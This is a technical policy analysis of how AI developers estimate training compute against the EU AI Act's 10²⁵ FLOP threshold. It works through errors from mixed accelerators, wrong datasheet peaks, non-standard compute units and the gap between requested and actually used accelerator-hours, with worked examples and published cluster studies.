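Casper and colleagues propose that developers produce an itemised report, like financial accounts, that justifies each estimate and exemption and that auditors can check. A meter makes it harder to omit a job from this report, but developers could still mislabel jobs. Suppose a project used 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for training and 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to generate private synthetic data, which puts it just above the EU threshold. If the developer labelled the data generation as a failed experiment, its declared total would fall below the threshold to 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the meter reading would stay the same. To catch this,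 an auditor would have to check whether the training data included output from the supposedly failed job.

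## How mixed accelerators distort a declared total

Organisations with their own clusters tend to accumulate different types of accelerator over time, as Narayanan, Santhanam and colleagues observed in *Heterogeneity-Aware Cluster Scheduling Policies for Deep Learning Workloads* (2020). A single training run may therefore use chips with very different speeds. To estimate its compute, a developer can count operations separately for each type of chip, or treat every chip in the cluster as an average one. Averaging is simpler, but it can put a model on the wrong side of a legal threshold even when the developer has counted the right jobs.

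### The average chip

The hardware formula, N × L × H × U, takes only one peak performance (H) and one utilisation (U). For a cluster with several types of chip, the European Commission tells developers to average the peaks, weighted by the number of chips of each type. It defines U as the average utilisation over the period of use but doesn't specify weights. The obvious choice is to weight U by the number of chips as well.

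The exact total needs no averages. The developer multiplies the number of chips of each type by their own peak, utilisation and running time, and adds the results:

C = (N₁ × H₁ × U₁ × L₁) + (N₂ × H₂ × U₂ × L₂) + …

Suppose a developer trains a model for 27.5 days on 8,000 A100s and 8,000 H100s. The A100s achieve 50% of their peak and the H100s 35%.

| | Chips | Peak, trillion FLOP/s | Utilisation | Total, 10²⁴ FLOP |
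|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100s | 8,000 | 312 | 50% | 2.965 |
| H100s | 8,000 | 989 | 35% | 6.580 |
| **Exact total** | 16,000 | | | **9.545** |
| **One average chip** | 16,000 | 650.5 | 42.5% | **10.510** |

The run used 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the EU threshold of 10²⁵. Calculating the total from the average utilisation gives 1.05 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold and 10% too high. The error arises because the H100s provide 76% of the cluster's peak capacity, but their lower utilisation gets only half the weight in the average.

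If the A100s achieved 35% and the H100s 50%, the average would still give 1.05 × 10²⁵, because it would combine the same numbers. The true total would be 1.15 × 10²⁵, so the estimate would now be 8% too low. If that run had lasted 25 days, the true total would have been 1.04 × 10²⁵ and the estimate 9.6 × 10²⁴, so a model above the threshold would have appeared to be below it.

For two types of chip, the amount by which the average overstates the total is

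N × L × s × (1 − s) × (H_fast − H_slow) × (U_slow − U_fast)

where N is the total number of chips and s is the share that are the faster type. A negative result means that the average understates the total. The error disappears if both types have the same peak or the same utilisation. It is also small when one type dominates. With the utilisations in the table, the overstatement reaches its maximum of about 10.5% when 40% of the chips are H100s, and falls to 3% when 90% are.

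These errors would usually fit within the Commission's 30% margin, though they would use up part of it. Utilisation usually ranges from 20% to 60%. If a cluster had equal numbers of A100s and H100s, with one type at 20% and the other at 60%, the true total would be 26% above or below the reported one. The error could exceed the margin in a cluster with three A100s for every H100. If the A100s achieved 20% and the H100s 60%, the true total would be 35% higher than the reported one.

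The developer can remove the error by weighting utilisation by peak capacity:

U = (8,000 × 312 × 50% + 8,000 × 989 × 35%) ÷ (8,000 × 312 + 8,000 × 989) = 38.6%

With this value, the formula gives 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the same as the exact total. The guidelines allow this correction because they don't specify how to weight utilisation and accept any sufficiently accurate method. But it requires a separate utilisation figure for each type of chip. A developer that assumed 50% for the whole cluster would report 1.24 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is further from the exact total than the result from using the average.

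### Why utilisation depends on the chip

Fast chips are often harder to keep busy because they need data more quickly. According to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the Shanghai company KunlunMeta, an H100 can read 3.35 trillion bytes per second from its memory. The H20, a slower version that Nvidia makes for the Chinese market, can read 4 trillion, although its peak is only 148 trillion FLOP/s. To run at its peak, an H100 must therefore perform about 295 operations for every byte it reads, while an H20 needs only 37.

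Suppose part of a training run performs 150 operations per byte moved to or from memory. An H20 could do this work at its full speed. An H100's memory would supply enough data for only 503 trillion operations per second, or 51% of its peak. This calculation, called the roofline model, gives an upper limit. Actual utilisation would be lower because the chips also spend time communicating with one another.

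Faster chips may also have to wait for slower ones. In the simplest form of parallel training, every chip receives an equal share of the data, and all must finish a step before any starts the next. An A100 at 50% utilisation performs 156 trillion operations per second. An H100 given the same amount of work would finish early and wait, so it would also average 156 trillion, or 16% of its peak. The average-chip method would then overstate the total by 37%. Developers can reduce the waiting by giving faster chips more data, which would also reduce the error.

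The gap in utilisation depends on the model as well. Narayanan and colleagues compared training speeds on several generations of Nvidia chips. A V100 trained ResNet-50, an image-recognition model, nearly ten times as fast as an older K80. For A3C, a reinforcement-learning model, it was only twice as fast. A developer can compare utilisation between two chips by dividing their relative speed by their relative peak:

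U_B ÷ U_A = (speed of B ÷ speed of A) ÷ (H_B ÷ H_A)

If the number formats did not change, the ratio of the chips' peaks was the same for both models, so the V100's utilisation relative to the K80's must have been about five times as high for ResNet-50 as for A3C. These chips are several generations old, and the gap may be smaller for today's large language models, which resemble one another more than ResNet-50 and A3C do. Even so, a developer should not assume that a utilisation measured on one type of chip applies to another.

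The same equation lets a developer fill in a missing value. If a short test shows that an H100 trains its model 2.2 times as fast as an A100, the H100's utilisation is 2.2 ÷ 3.17, or about 69%, of the A100's. If the A100's utilisation is 50%, the H100's is about 35%. Public benchmarks such as MLPerf, an industry suite, offer a more independent comparison because they fix the model, the data and the required accuracy across chips. However, a ratio from a benchmark model may not hold for the developer's own model, as the difference between ResNet-50 and A3C shows.

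The 15-point gap in the worked example is an assumption. Records from a large training run on mixed chips, with the hours and measured speed of each type, would show how realistic it is.

A developer can also avoid the problem by counting training steps. Gavel, a scheduler built by Narayanan and colleagues, moves jobs between types of chip and adds up the progress each job makes on each type. In one example, a job completes four steps per second on a V100 and two on a P100. If it spends 60% of its time on the V100 and 40% on the P100, it averages 3.2 steps per second. Multiplying this average by the length of the run in seconds and the number of operations in each step gives the total, without needing figures for the chips' peak performance or utilisation.

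This works because a training step with the same model and amount of data requires the same operations on any chip. For the same reason, mixing chips does not affect the architecture-based estimate. If the run in the worked example had trained a 200-billion-parameter model on 7.95 trillion tokens, 6 × P × D would give the correct 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But a regulator comparing the two estimates might not notice the error in the average, because honest estimates for the same model often differ by far more than 10%.

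### Chips that run for different times

The error can grow when some chips join late or leave early. Suppose the A100s and H100s from the example start together, but the developer moves the H100s to other work after 15 days, while the A100s continue until day 40. The chips still run for 27.5 days on average, so a developer that used one average for the whole run would get the same total as before.

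| Method | Total | Error |
|---|---|---|
| One average, weighted by number of chips | 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 33% too high |
| One average, weighted by accelerator-hours | 8.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 10% too high |
| Separate averages for days 1–15 and days 16–40 | 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 7% too high |
| Separate totals for A100s and H100s | 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | None |

If the H100s had stayed for 40 days and the A100s for 15, the exact total would have been 1.12 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The average weighted by number of chips would have given a figure 6% too low.

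The third method in the table follows the Commission's rule for runs in which the number of chips changes. The remaining 7% comes from the first 15 days, when both types are running.

A constant number of chips does not guarantee a constant mix. If the developer replaced 8,000 A100s with 8,000 H100s halfway through a run, the number of chips would stay the same while their combined peak throughput more than tripled. It would be safer to start a new period whenever the mix changes, or to keep a separate total for each chip type from the beginning. The scheduler's log usually contains the hours needed for either method.

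### Choosing the right line of the datasheet

Copying the wrong peak from a datasheet can cause a much larger error. Besides a peak for each number format, the datasheet may list a higher one for work that the chip can partly skip.

Nvidia's chips can skip multiplications by zero when two of every four parameters in a model are zero, a pattern Nvidia calls 2:4 sparsity. The "sparse" peak counts the skipped multiplications as if the chip had performed them, so it is twice the "dense" peak. According to Li and colleagues, Nvidia gives a sparse peak of 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for the H100 in 16-bit formats, which a developer must halve to get the dense peak of 989 trillion. AMD lists both peaks for its MI300X, 2,615 trillion sparse and 1,307 trillion dense. Peak speeds in FP8 are twice those in 16-bit formats.

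In the worked example, each H100 performs 346 trillion operations per second. This is a different percentage of each peak:

| Line of the datasheet | H100 peak, trillion FLOP/s | Correct utilisation | Total for the H100s if the developer uses 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16, dense | 989 | 35% | 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| BF16, sparse | 1,979 | 17.5% | 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| FP8, dense | 1,979 | 17.5% | 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
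| FP8, sparse | 3,958 | 8.7% | 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

Any line's peak gives the right total if the developer also measures utilisation against that peak. If the developer instead multiplies the 35% utilisation by a peak from a different line, the H100s' total is two or four times too high. Including the A100s, the whole run would then appear to have used 1.6 × 10²⁵ or 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 9.5 × 10²⁴. Conversely, a developer that measured 17.5% against the FP8 peak but multiplied it by the BF16 peak would count only half of the H100s' operations.

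An inspector could not always find the mistake from the peak alone, because 1,979 trillion operations per second is correct for both sparse BF16 and dense FP8. The developer needs to record the format and the type of sparsity next to the peak.

An assumed utilisation rate is also tied to a particular peak figure. The Commission's examples apply 50% utilisation to dense 16-bit peaks. A developer that applied 50% to the H100's dense FP8 peak would be assuming that each chip performed 989 trillion operations per second, the most it could achieve in BF16. This might be too optimistic even for a run that used FP8, because a chip that calculates twice as fast also needs data twice as fast if each number still takes up the same space.

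Erben and colleagues advise developers to use the peak for the format in which the chips trained the model. Many runs mix FP32 with a shorter format, but the FP32 work is usually negligible next to the matrix multiplications, so the developer can use the peak for the shorter format. If the format changes between phases of training, so should the peak in the formula. Mixed clusters may need two formats at once, since A100s do not support FP8 and a run might use BF16 on its A100s and FP8 on its H100s. Their peaks would then differ by a factor of more than six, and the average-chip method would be more sensitive to differences in utilisation.

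Their advice on sparsity is harder to apply. They recommend counting only operations that involve non-zero parameters, but also using the sparse peak in the hardware formula. If the developer measured utilisation against the sparse peak in the usual way, the result would include the multiplications that the chip skipped. To follow both recommendations, the developer would have to exclude the skipped operations when calculating utilisation.

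They also discuss BitNet, a design that replaces ordinary multiplications with much simpler operations on one-bit numbers. They suggest that for such models the 6 in 6 × P × D could fall to as little as 0.16, which is 6 divided by about 38, the factor by which BitNet reduces the energy needed for each operation. But using less energy per operation does not necessarily reduce the number of operations. The Commission's rule counts every operation equally, whatever its format, so a saving in energy would not justify a lower total.

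The right peak is harder to find for some chips from other manufacturers. Li and colleagues report several examples:

- Huawei has never published chip-level specifications for its Ascend 910B. An analysis by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, based on a dismantled chip, estimates its 16-bit peak at about 400 trillion FLOP/s. Li and colleagues use 376 trillion, with an uncertainty of 6%.
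- Several websites list AMD's MI308X at 82 trillion FLOP/s in FP16. This is the speed of its general-purpose units. The official peak for matrix multiplication, which matters for AI training, is 233 trillion.
- Hygon sells a K100 with an FP16 peak of 24.5 trillion FLOP/s and a K100-AI with a peak of 192 trillion.

Similar product names make it more likely that an inventory will list the wrong accelerator. The MI308X is a version of the MI300X for the Chinese market, with the same memory but much slower arithmetic. An inventory that listed MI308Xs as MI300Xs would overstate their computing capacity by a factor of 5.6.

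### Converting different chips into one unit

Operators often want one number for a whole cluster. A common choice is the H100-equivalent, which an operator can calculate by dividing each chip's peak throughput by an H100's. An A100 counts as 312 ÷ 989, or 0.32, H100s, so the 16,000 chips in the worked example equal about 10,500 H100s.

This conversion does not correct the error in the average. If the developer multiplied the 10,500 H100-equivalents by the average utilisation of 42.5%, it would again report 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP. To get the correct average of 38.6%, it would have to average utilisation per H100-equivalent instead of per chip.

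Other units are used for billing, trading or scheduling, and some measure more than arithmetic. Li and colleagues found at least five definitions of the "standard" or "standardised" compute unit (SCU). The exchange operator CME Group and the data company Silicon Data use an SCU for futures contracts on computing power. Eric Kohlenberg has proposed a different SCU for contracts between buyers and sellers. The Chinese company DataCanvas bills customers in its own unit, the DCU. A proposal called COIL defines its unit by energy.

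| Unit | One unit represents | What a developer would still need to calculate FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalent | The peak of one H100 | Running time and utilisation |
| CME and Silicon Data SCU | One H100 working in FP16 for an hour, with fixed conversion rates for other chips | The conversion rates and utilisation |
| DataCanvas DCU | 312 trillion FLOP/s in FP16 for an hour | The conversion rates and utilisation |
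| Kohlenberg SCU | A weighted mix of arithmetic speed, memory capacity and memory speed | The chip types, their hours and utilisation |
| Slurm billing unit | Whatever the cluster's administrator decides | The chip types, their hours and utilisation |
| COIL unit | 20 kilowatt-hours of delivered computing | The energy per operation on each chip |

Slurm, a scheduler that many research clusters use, lets administrators assign a billing weight to each resource. In Li and colleagues' example, a processor core counts as one unit per hour, a gigabyte of memory as 0.25 units and an A100 as five units. If the administrator adds these together, a job with 8 A100s, 64 cores and 512 gigabytes of memory is billed 232 units per hour. A job with the same A100s but only 16 cores and 128 gigabytes is billed 88. The first bill is 2.6 times the second, although both jobs have the same peak performance for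 AI training.

Billing weights can be fair without being proportional to speed, because administrators may want to charge more for scarce or expensive hardware. They may also change the weights over time. An auditor estimating training compute should therefore ask how many accelerator-hours of each chip type the bill covers.

The weights in Kohlenberg's unit are public but misleading. The formula gives 50% of the weight to the chip's arithmetic speed, 20% each to memory capacity and memory speed, and 10% to the processor, but it applies these percentages to numbers in different units. For an H100, arithmetic contributes 0.5 × 989, or 494.5 points, while memory speed contributes 0.2 × 3,350, or 670 points. Memory speed therefore makes up 56% of the H100's score and arithmetic only 41%. If the formula measured memory speed in terabytes per second instead of gigabytes per second, memory speed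 would contribute less than one point.

The choice of reference chip matters less, because if every chip's conversion rate is proportional to its peak performance, switching the reference from an H100 to a newer chip scales all the rates equally and leaves the ratios between them unchanged. Problems arise when some rates come from datasheets and others from tests.

### China's capacity statistics

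China also converts different chips into one unit, but it does so to measure national computing capacity. According to Li and colleagues, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology leads a system that measures processors, GPUs and other accelerators by their theoretical peak FP32 performance, in exaFLOP/s (10¹⁸ FLOP/s). The system covers capacity that is operating, under construction or planned.

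Operators report every quarter. Random inspections cover at least a tenth of machine rooms, and provincial authorities check electricity and network meters. These checks give the figures some independent support, which the compute totals that developers declare under the EU AI Act do not automatically have. The inspections can help confirm that the machines exist and are drawing power, but they do not show how many operations went into a particular model.

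The FP32 figures would also need careful conversion. The FP32 peak of an H100's general-purpose units is about a fifteenth of its dense 16-bit peak. If the operator used that FP32 peak, one exaFLOP/s would represent about 15,000 H100s. If it instead halved the 16-bit peak to allow for the longer format, the same figure would represent only about 2,000. To estimate from the statistics how much AI training a data centre could support, an analyst would have to know which conversion the operator had used and which chips it owned.

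A national standard that takes effect on 1 November 2026, GB/T 47514—2026, may make the figures more useful because it includes methods for comparing different types of chip and for measuring computing while the hardware runs. Li and colleagues still describe the existing statistics as a measure of total capacity, since quarterly reports are far too infrequent for scheduling individual jobs.

### The D-PIN score

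Li and colleagues argue that datasheets cannot show how much computing a chip will deliver in practice. They propose a measure, the D-PIN standardised compute unit, in which an H100 scores 1. The datasheet version is a weighted average of five properties, each relative to the H100's: arithmetic speed (35%), memory speed (25%), memory capacity (20%), the speed of connections between chips (15%) and energy efficiency (5%).

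They compare this score with a calibrated one, which they derive from benchmarks and real work on their own platform:

| Chip | 16-bit peak relative to an H100 | Datasheet score | Calibrated score | Datasheet score compared with calibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 1.00 | 1.26 | 1.14 | +10.5% |
| AMD MI300X | 1.32 | 1.55 | 0.89 | +74.2% |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.74 | −31.1% |
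| MetaX C500 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.68 | −30.9% |

If the calibrated scores are right, the datasheet score greatly overrates the MI300X and underrates the two Chinese chips. Li and colleagues confirmed the MI300X's main specifications against AMD's published figures, so they rule out wrong inputs as the cause.

The weights are a more plausible cause, because Li and colleagues chose them from experience and have not yet fitted them to test results. But different weights could not close the gap for the MI300X. Its lowest value relative to the H100 on any of the five properties is 0.996, for connections between chips, so no weighted average of the five could be as low as 0.89. Either the MI300X performed worse on the platform than its specifications suggest, perhaps because of its software, or the tests suited the other chips better.

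Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is correct. Li and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can reproduce the calibrated scores from public specifications, and they have yet to release the test conditions and raw results. They also have a commercial interest in the conclusion because their employer, KunlunMeta, publishes the D-PIN white paper and would benefit if buyers and sellers of computing power adopted its unit. They present the system partly as a way to make Chinese chips easier to trade and to compare with foreign ones.

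Even if the calibrated scores are accurate, they cannot replace peak performance and utilisation in a training estimate. An H100 training a model at 40% utilisation performs 396 trillion operations per second. If the calibrated scores measured training arithmetic, a C500 would perform 68% as many, or 269 trillion, which is more than its peak of 240 trillion. The scores must therefore reflect other work too, or advantages such as memory that do not increase the number of operations.

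Li and colleagues tested the system at a site in Shanghai with ten servers of eight accelerators each. Two servers had H20s, one had MI300Xs, one had MI308Xs, two had C500s and four had Ascend 910Bs. The 80 chips have a combined 16-bit peak equal to that of about 31 H100s. Their D-PIN scores add up to about 63, or 59.5 after a deduction for communication between the chips. A regulator that treated D-PIN units as H100-equivalents would credit the site with roughly twice its actual peak for AI training.

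The total also mixes calibrated scores with datasheet scores. Li and colleagues had no calibrated results for the H20s or MI308Xs, so they used datasheet scores for those three servers. As a result, the MI308X scores 1.12 and the MI300X only 0.89, although the MI300X is more than five times as fast at arithmetic and has the same memory.

In August 2026 the site billed for about 33,000 unit-hours. Li and colleagues point out that this matches 59.5 units running for 720 hours at 78% utilisation. The match shows that the billing is consistent, but it does not test the scores, because the bills are also based on capacity multiplied by utilisation. If every score were twice as high, the calculated total and the bills would both double and still agree. An independent laboratory could test the scores better by training the same model on each type of chip and publishing the speeds. Developers could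 then compare each chip's achieved operations with its peak to get the separate utilisation figures that an exact total requires.

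## How far requested accelerators differ from accelerators used

Even with the correct peak speed for every chip, a developer needs to know how many hours to multiply it by, and a cluster's records may contain several different figures. After a user requests chips, the job has to be allocated them and start up, and it is then active for only part of the time. Each stage loses some time or speed, so a total based on requested hours can be much higher than the number of operations the chips performed.

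*Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (2025), a paper on Google's TPU clusters, divides these losses into three parts. Scheduling goodput is the share of time when all the chips a job needs are available at once. Runtime goodput measures how well the software keeps a job running once it has its chips, and slow data loading or inefficient saving of the model can lower it. Program goodput measures how well the job's own code uses the chips. Each measure applies to what the previous one leaves, so a cluster with values of 90%, 90% and 40% would deliver 32% of its potential.

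### One job, three counts of hours

Suppose a developer requests 1,024 H100s for 720 hours. The scheduler allocates all of them, and the run finishes after 600 hours. The chips are active for 90% of that time, and while active they achieve 40% of their peak throughput. If that peak is 989 trillion FLOP/s per chip, the European Commission's figure, the chips perform 7.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

The developer could base its estimate on any of three counts of accelerator-hours:

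| Hours counted | Accelerator-hours | Utilisation that gives the correct total | Total if the developer assumes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | 737,280 | 30% | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Allocated | 614,400 | 36% | 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Active | 552,960 | 40% | 9.8 × 10²³ FLOP |

A declaration based on requested hours and 50% utilisation would be 1.67 times the true total. Unused hours contribute a factor of 1.2, inactive time 1.11 and the overestimated utilisation 1.25. The true total would be 40% below the declared one, outside the Commission's 30% margin. If the developer took the hours from the scheduler's log instead, the true total would be 28% below the declared one, just inside the margin, even though the assumed utilisation would still be too high.

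A measured utilisation also applies only to the hours over which it was measured. If the developer multiplied the measured 40% by the requested hours, its total would be 33% too high. If it multiplied the whole-run average of 36% by the active hours, it would subtract the inactive time twice and report a total 10% too low.

### From request to allocation

Requested hours are a poor guide to how long a job runs. Sheinberg and colleagues followed 7,399 jobs on Princeton University's 319 A100s over ten days in autumn 2024 and published the results in October 2026. Only about 20% of the requested durations were within a factor of two of the actual runtime, and many were off by more than a factor of ten.

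Users have a reason to request more time than they need, because the scheduler stops a job that reaches its time limit, as happened to 34% of the jobs. Some users had probably underestimated the time they needed, but others plan for the cut-off by saving their progress and continuing in a new job. A single training run can therefore appear in the log as several jobs, and a developer that counted only the last one would declare too little compute.

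On a shared cluster, a job that finishes early normally releases its chips, and other people can use the remaining hours. A developer that declared its requested hours would then be counting time when someone else was using the chips. A company that has rented a whole cluster for a fixed period keeps and pays for the unused hours, but no training takes place in them.

The number of chips can fall short of the request too. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale*, studied six months of records from a cluster that 81 departments of the Chinese company Alibaba share. It has 155,410 GPUs from several manufacturers. They found that many GPUs stood idle while users were waiting for some, for three main reasons:

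- The free GPUs were in the wrong places. A job that needs eight GPUs in one machine cannot use eight that are spread over several machines.
- The machine had free GPUs but no free processor cores to prepare their data.
- The free GPUs were too far apart in the network. Machines connected to the same switch exchanged data 27% faster in one test, so users often require all the GPUs for a large job to be under one switch.

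The last requirement is especially hard to meet for large jobs. Li, Yang and colleagues found that the idle capacity could fit eight jobs of 128 A100s each if a job's GPUs could be under different switches, but none if they had to be under the same one. A developer may therefore have to wait, accept fewer chips or accept slower communication, which lowers utilisation.

Users also reserve more GPUs than they normally need, to cope with busy periods and equipment failures. High-priority jobs alone took up 68% of Alibaba's GPUs. The company raised the total to 93% by lending idle GPUs to low-priority jobs, while letting the original users take them back. A borrowed GPU may appear both in one department's reservation and in another department's job, so an auditor who added up the reservations and the jobs could count it twice.

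The Alibaba records also suggest that errors from averaging chip types should rarely matter. Although the cluster contains more than a dozen types of accelerator, fewer than 1% of jobs used more than one type, and over 99% specified a model. For most jobs on a mixed cluster, the developer can look up which chip the job ran on instead of averaging.

### Start-up and restarts

After a job receives its chips, they sit idle while the machines load software and data and connect to one another. *BootSeer* (2025), a study of these delays in training large language models, reports that jobs on more than 100 GPUs typically took six to seven minutes from submission to the start of training. Larger jobs had longer delays and also leave more chips idle.

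A single seven-minute start takes about 120 accelerator-hours on the 1,024 H100s, only 0.02% of the 614,400 allocated. But a large run may have to restart many times. If a failure stopped the whole run every three hours and each restart took seven minutes, the chips would lose about 4% of their time. If hardware failed every 30 minutes, as it does in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, they would lose 23%. Developers of the largest models therefore have to recover in less than seven minutes, or keep the rest of the cluster working while they replace the failed part.

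Much of the startup delay depends on whether the machine already has the software. In *The Missing Adapter Layer for Research Computing*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) describe a small university cluster where a researcher's workspace took about five minutes to start if the machine had to download its software, and about 20 seconds otherwise. A training run may likewise start faster when it restarts on the same machines.

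Restarts lowered average utilisation in one recent large run. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a utilisation of 21% for steady pre-training of Beam, the company's first open-weight model, but 18% once the average includes warm-up periods after restarts. A developer that applied the steady figure to the whole run would overstate the total number of operations by about 17%. To avoid this error, Erben and colleagues ask for utilisation logs that cover the entire duration of training.

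### Jobs that never became ready

Some jobs receive their chips but never get through start-up. Zhang and Liao (2026), in *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters*, analysed the records that Alibaba released with its study. They counted a job as ready once it had its GPUs, had downloaded and started its software, and had finished preparing to run. Of the 40.1 million executions recorded, 52.70% never became ready. In all but one case the machine had enough GPUs for the request, so a shortage of GPUs was not the cause.

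The 52.70% is a share of records, not accelerator-hours. A one-GPU run that failed within a minute counts as much as a run that used hundreds of GPUs for weeks. The trace covers about 14 million jobs, so many jobs must have produced several records. A job that failed to start three times and succeeded on the fourth could add three failures to the count, even if the failed attempts held GPUs only briefly.

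At Princeton, about 18% of jobs never used their GPUs, but they held only 2.82% of the reserved GPU time. Most of these jobs lasted less than a minute, and those short jobs made up 14% of all jobs and 0.02% of the reserved time. Sheinberg and colleagues suspect that many users had requested a GPU by accident. Most of the wasted time came from the 0.6% of jobs that kept a GPU idle for more than eight hours.

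Zhang and Liao do not give the share of accelerator-hours that belonged to jobs that never became ready, but their statistics suggest that it was lower than 52.70%. The declared duration was 25 minutes or less for half of the records and 4.65 hours or less for 90%, yet the average was 5.2 hours. The longest tenth of the records must therefore account for at least 60% of all declared hours. In that tenth, 64% became ready, compared with 47% overall. This is only a rough indication, because jobs use different numbers of GPUs and may not hold them for the full declared duration.

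Converting the share into hours would also require a reliable total. Zhang and Liao estimate that jobs demanded 255 million GPU-hours, less than half of the 588 million that the machines supplied. Li, Yang and colleagues, using records from the same cluster, report that jobs occupied 93% of its GPUs. The two calculations evidently count different things, so an auditor who receives an "allocation rate" should ask which quantities the operator used as the numerator and denominator.

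The type of job matters even more than its length:

| Type of job | Share of records | Became ready |
|---|---|---|
| Offline inference, such as evaluating models or generating data in bulk | 79.7% | 42.4% |
| Training | 7.4% | 91.6% |
| All types | 100% | 47.3% |

Offline inference accounts for about 87% of the records that never became ready, and training for only about 1%. Nearly all offline inference at Alibaba runs at low priority, so higher-priority jobs can interrupt it. Some offline inference jobs may have lost their GPUs before they finished starting. The 8.4% of training records that never became ready is more relevant to an estimate of training compute, but it is a share of records, not of compute.

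Zhang and Liao also report that, in simulations, jobs that never became ready held 43.64% of a cluster's GPUs, and that a better scheduler could reduce this to 27.15%. They admitted batches of past jobs to three model clusters in different orders, assuming that each job would become ready or fail as it had in reality. They usually submitted more work than the cluster could hold, up to two and a half times its capacity. The results compare ways of choosing between jobs on an overcrowded cluster. They do not measure how much of Alibaba's computing time went to waste, so they are not a sound basis for adjusting a developer's declared total.

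### Activity

A running job may still use its chips very little. Sheinberg and colleagues found that multiprocessor activity averaged 29% across the whole Princeton cluster over the ten days, equivalent to about 93 of the 319 GPUs working constantly while the rest were idle.

Half of the jobs had an average activity below 5%. The cluster average is much higher because it gives more weight to jobs that hold more GPU time, and long jobs tended to be more active. Only 10% of single-GPU jobs, which made up 95% of all jobs, were active more than half the time on average, compared with 33% of single-GPU jobs that ran for over eight hours.

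Chips sat idle even though users faced a median wait of nearly two hours for one GPU and two days for several. Some of the waste probably results from the rule that a job gets a whole GPU even if it needs only a small part of one. At Alibaba, users could share GPUs but rarely did, even though services that answer requests in real time had a median activity of only 6%. Jobs on the same GPU can slow each other down, and large models often fill its memory while leaving its arithmetic units idle.

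Even a well-organised training job leaves its accelerators idle some of the time. Sheinberg and colleagues examined a job, probably AI training, that ran for 12 hours on 16 GPUs in four machines. Its GPUs were idle for about one second in every seven while they exchanged data and waited for one another. That amounts to about 27 of the job's 192 accelerator-hours, although Sheinberg and colleagues report 21. Each machine had a single network connection, which the job used at full capacity for two seconds at a time. Clusters built for large training runs have much faster networks, so their idle periods may be shorter.

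Evaluation jobs can have longer gaps. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) describes one that tested a model's programming ability. The GPU generated the answers, then sat idle for the last 42 seconds, 19% of the job's time, while ordinary processors checked them. In other tests the checking took up to 30 minutes. The Commission lets developers leave evaluations out of the total, but a developer that counted all the hours on its cluster would include both the evaluation and the idle time.

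### From activity to operations

The Princeton average of 29% cannot replace utilisation in the Commission's formula, because it includes time spent waiting for data. Developers of large models usually report model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), which they calculate from the speed at which the model processes tokens. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) notes that when memory speed limits the work, MFU can fall while a GPU still appears busy.

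Suppose the 1,024 H100s trained a model with 70 billion parameters. Each token would take about 6 × 70 billion, or 4.2 × 10¹¹, operations. If the developer's software showed 868,000 tokens per second over the 600 hours, the chips would have performed 3.65 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. Their combined peak is 1.01 × 10¹⁸, so MFU would be 36%. This averages over all the allocated time, including the inactive tenth. If the developer had measured speed only while the chips were active, it would have seen about 965,000 tokens per second and an MFU of 40%. A published MFU is therefore hard to use unless the developer explains which hours it covers.

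Software can change how much work the same chip does in an hour. Alibaba's engineers found that one accelerator, which they call XPU-A, had better specifications than Nvidia's H20 but initially ran generative models at only 80% of the H20's speed. After they rewrote parts of the software, XPU-A answered queries with language models up to 43% faster.

### Whether this applies to the largest training runs

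We can't learn much directly from either cluster about how a leading AI company trains its largest models. Princeton's is a general research cluster, where the chemistry department used 38% of the reserved GPU time and computer science only 5%. Just seven of the 7,399 jobs used more than one machine. Alibaba's cluster is far larger. One job there used more than 2,000 high-end GPUs at once and over 800,000 GPU-hours in total. But the records exclude the pre-training of Alibaba's largest models, which the company runs on separate clusters.

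Several of the losses should be much smaller in frontier training. One job may fill a cluster for two to four months, the usual length of such runs according to Erben and colleagues. A company would quickly notice if thousands of its chips never started or sat idle for eight hours. Alibaba's records partly support this, since training jobs there had the highest activity of any job type and kept their GPUs busy day and night.

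Requested hours can also mislead because a company that owns a cluster, or rents one for a year, does not request it separately for each model. It may run experiments before the main training run and evaluations during it, and keep some machines as spares. An outsider who knew only the size of the cluster and the dates of the run would count all of this as training.

The loss that certainly remains is the gap between peak and achieved speed. These are some of the published figures, with the most recent first:

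| Training | Utilisation | Result of assuming 50%, relative to the true total |
|---|---|---|
| Beam, steady pre-training | 21% | 2.4 times |
| Beam, pre-training including restarts | 18% | 2.8 times |
| Beam, midtraining | 13.7% and 7.7% | 3.6 and 6.5 times |
| Nvidia's internal clusters, two-week average | About 20% | 2.5 times |
| Nvidia research group, jobs on 1,024 H100s | 35% | 1.4 times |
| Usual range for language models, according to Erben and colleagues | 20% to 60% | 2.5 to 0.8 times |

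Most of Beam's utilisation figures are below the range that Erben and colleagues give, which is based on work from 2022. Unlike many models of that time, Beam is a mixture-of-experts model, with 501 billion parameters of which only 23.4 billion are active for each token. The chips have to store and coordinate all the experts while doing the arithmetic for only a few, which may partly explain the low utilisation. Midtraining, a stage between pre-training and the final tuning, prepared Beam for texts of up to a million tokens, and the 6 × P × D shortcut would underestimate utilisation for texts that long. Some of the difference between Beam and older models could also come from developers calculating utilisation against peak speeds for different number formats.

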